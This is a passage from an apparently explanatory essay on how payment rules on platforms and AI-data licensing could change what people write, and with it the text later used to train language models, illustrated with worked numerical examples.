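This is positive whenever p is above 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, so participants could expect to profit from sharing posts they thought were probably false. The follower rewards had the same ratio and therefore the same cut-off. If the penalty were as large as the reward, participants could expect to profit only from sharing posts that were more likely true than false.

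Participants did not write anything, so the experiment can't show how accuracy rewards would change what people write. Accurate writing can also be divisive. A writer could earn a reward for a true story about a crime while using the story to blame everyone who shares the offender's religion.

### Entry fees that fund larger prizes

Both accuracy schemes need someone to judge the content. Researchers have also proposed rules that would change who competes for payments and how much the winners earn.

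In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) study a platform that charges creators a fee and adds the money to the prizes. Each creator chooses a quality between 0 and 1, and higher quality costs more to produce. Suppose there are three creators, the cost equals the quality, and the platform initially pays 0.5 to each of the best two. The platform then charges each creator 0.5 and uses the money to raise the prizes to 1.5 for first place and 0.5 each for second and third. After the fee, only the first-place creator gains anything from the prizes.

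Creators sometimes aim much higher when they have more to gain from coming first. The expected quality of the best piece rises from 0.45 to 0.6, but the average stays at one-third because creators who are unlikely to win put in less effort. Readers who see only the best piece benefit, but a web crawl that collects all three pieces does not contain better writing on average.

If the platform pays creators in proportion to quality, the fee instead drives out those who find good work hardest to produce. In a simulation with 30 creators, any fee lowered the total quality of their work. A small fee improved measures that gave more weight to the best work, but a large fee made those worse too.

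These results assume that the platform can measure quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that quality can mean the probability that a user engages with a piece after seeing it. If a platform used that measure, the fees would fund larger prizes for engagement, giving creators more reason to write divisively wherever that increases engagement. X already requires creators to buy a subscription, which works somewhat like an entry fee, and from late 2024 it used subscription revenue to pay for engagement.

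### Bonuses that discourage generic AI content

Another proposal tries to make human writing more profitable without detecting AI. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) models creators who can either make something by hand, at a cost, or let AI produce something typical for free. AI therefore floods the market with common kinds of content and leaves some niches short of supply. A piece earns:

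revenue = creator's share × (demand for that kind of piece ÷ supply)^α

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly crowding reduces revenue. Suppose α is 0.5, the creator's share is 70%, and demand in a niche is four times the supply. A piece there earns the creator 0.7 × 4^0.5 = 1.4. If writing it by hand costs 1, the profit is 0.4. If AI pieces earn 0.5 on average at no cost, the creator uses AI because it is more profitable.

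The platform then adds a bonus of 0.3 for any piece that earns at least 1. The handmade piece now makes a profit of 0.7. If one AI piece in ten lands in the niche, the average profit on AI pieces rises only to 0.53. Creators switch to writing by hand until the extra supply makes the two options equally profitable. Chaimanowong shows that such a bonus can raise the platform's own profit and leave less AI-made content for future models to train on.

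The model's main assumption is that creators who use AI put no effort into customising the result. A creator who can, with little effort, get a chatbot to write what a niche lacks would also collect the bonus. The model also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant, and it assumes that human work is different from AI work, not that it is better.

The bonus rewards writing that is in demand and hard to get from AI. If chatbots usually write politely because of their post-training, angry partisan writing could qualify. The platform would then pay extra for a style it might want to discourage, and the human-written share of the text would become more divisive.

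### When AI companies pay for text

Writers can earn income from AI companies as well as from platforms and advertisers. AI companies pay for text, and what they count when setting payments could influence what people write. Chaimanowong distinguishes payments made before an AI model produces anything, such as fees for training data, from payments that depend on what it produces.

| What the AI company pays for | Writing that would earn more |
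|---|---|
| Access to an existing archive, for a fixed fee | None, unless the publisher expects to renew the deal |
| Amount of text | More and longer pieces |
| Use in AI answers | Pieces that answer questions people often ask |
| Influence on the model's output | Pieces that supply something other texts lack |

These are predictions from the payment rules, not measured effects. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund shares income from licensing images and other work to AI developers, based on how much each person contributed. Chaimanowong warns that payment by volume could lead people to submit large amounts of AI-made material. For text, this rule would favour the fast writer from the hourly example even more than payment per view does, because posts would earn money even if nobody read them.

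Payment for use in answers is closer to Medium's payment for reading. According to Digiday, Yahoo is the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, through which publishers can earn money when AI search uses their content. Such payments should favour clear facts over insults if people mostly ask factual questions. But if users ask for the best attack on a politician, the most useful source may be divisive.

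Payment by influence needs a way to divide credit. Data Shapley is one method. It measures how much each supplier's text improves a model, averaged over every order in which a developer could add the suppliers. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test with only publisher A's text, 40 with only B's, 80 with both and 0 with neither. The credit is:

A = (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50

B = (40 + 20) ÷ 2 = 30

Supplier A improves the score by 60 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second. Supplier B improves it by 40 if added first and by 20 if added second. Twenty suppliers would require testing more than a million combinations, which is why Chaimanowong describes the method as practical only for a few large suppliers. Some approximations need less computation, but researchers disagree about how well they work for large models.

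The test also determines which text earns money. If it measures factual accuracy, a publisher gains by reporting facts that nobody else has. If it measures how many people like the model's campaign messages, divisive text could earn more, since in El and Zou's experiment, training models to win simulated votes made their messages more populist.

A licence affects writers only if some of the money reaches them. A news site could sell its archive to an AI company for a fixed fee and keep paying its journalists by the click. The journalists would have the same incentives as before, even though the AI company's fee didn't depend on how much attention their articles got.

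### Showing which accounts earn money

Without payment records, nobody outside a platform can tell whether a new rule has changed what paid creators write. WHAT TO FIX, a group that campaigns for oversight of these payments, asked the European Parliament in October 2025 to require more disclosure. Its proposals, described by WHAT TO FIX (2025), are:

- a label on each account that shows whether it can earn money from the platform
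- a searchable archive of paid accounts and the periods when they were enrolled, with owners and earnings added later
- regular figures on payment restrictions, successful appeals, and the share of rule violations that involve paid accounts
- public explanations of the payment rules and how the platform enforces them

WHAT TO FIX has built a prototype archive from six years of lists published by Meta, which it describes as the only company that discloses who belongs to its payment schemes. In its submission on data access under the EU's Digital Services Act, the group also asked that researchers be able to see the payment history of restricted accounts and the geographic origin of paid pages that publish in EU languages.

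That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. In *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026), the advocacy group WHAT TO FIX rated how well seven platforms' risk reports covered their payment schemes. Scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. The group rated what the platforms disclosed, so a low score does not show that a platform's payments did more harm.

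An archive would help show who was paid in cases like the 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-made protest videos. More than 60 of them had passed the 10,000 followers needed for TikTok's payments, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays*. Almost nine in ten could not yet have qualified. Some creators hoped to sell their accounts instead. An archive of TikTok's payments would not include income from account sales, and a sold account's record could wrongly link the new owner's posts to the old owner's payments.

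For training data, the enrolment dates matter most. A researcher could match them to post dates to separate what a creator wrote before, during and after being paid. Those three sets of posts would be the comparison groups for the missing experiment on language models.

An archive would also make data weighting more precise. In the earlier example, reducing the weight of every post written after a scheme began affected 199 unchanged posts for each one that payment had changed. With an archive, a developer could reduce the weight of paid creators' posts alone. Payment had changed a tenth of those, so this would affect nine unchanged posts for each changed one.

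The archive still would not show which posts payment had changed. It would miss people who write for attention because they hope to qualify for payment, the group that changed most on Sina. A list of paid social media accounts also leaves out news sites that pay their own writers by the click, which probably matter more for models trained on web crawls.

### Old text stays in the archives

A new payment rule affects only what people write next. The crawls behind Olmo 3, for example, ended before X introduced Original Content Rewards.

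Suppose an archive contains ten years of posts, 20% of them divisive. A new rule then halves the divisive share of new posts, and people keep writing the same amount each year. After one year, the divisive share of the whole archive has fallen only to 19.1%:

(10 × 20% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 11 = 19.1%

After ten years it is still 15%. Writing may also change more slowly than in this example. German YouTube creators who lost access to payments kept making the same share of mainstream content, so some writers may keep a style they adopted under the old rule.

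A developer who continues training a model on only the latest year's posts would get the full benefit after one year, with a divisive share of 10%. For a model trained on the whole archive, only weighting, of the two corrections, can reduce the influence of the older divisive text.
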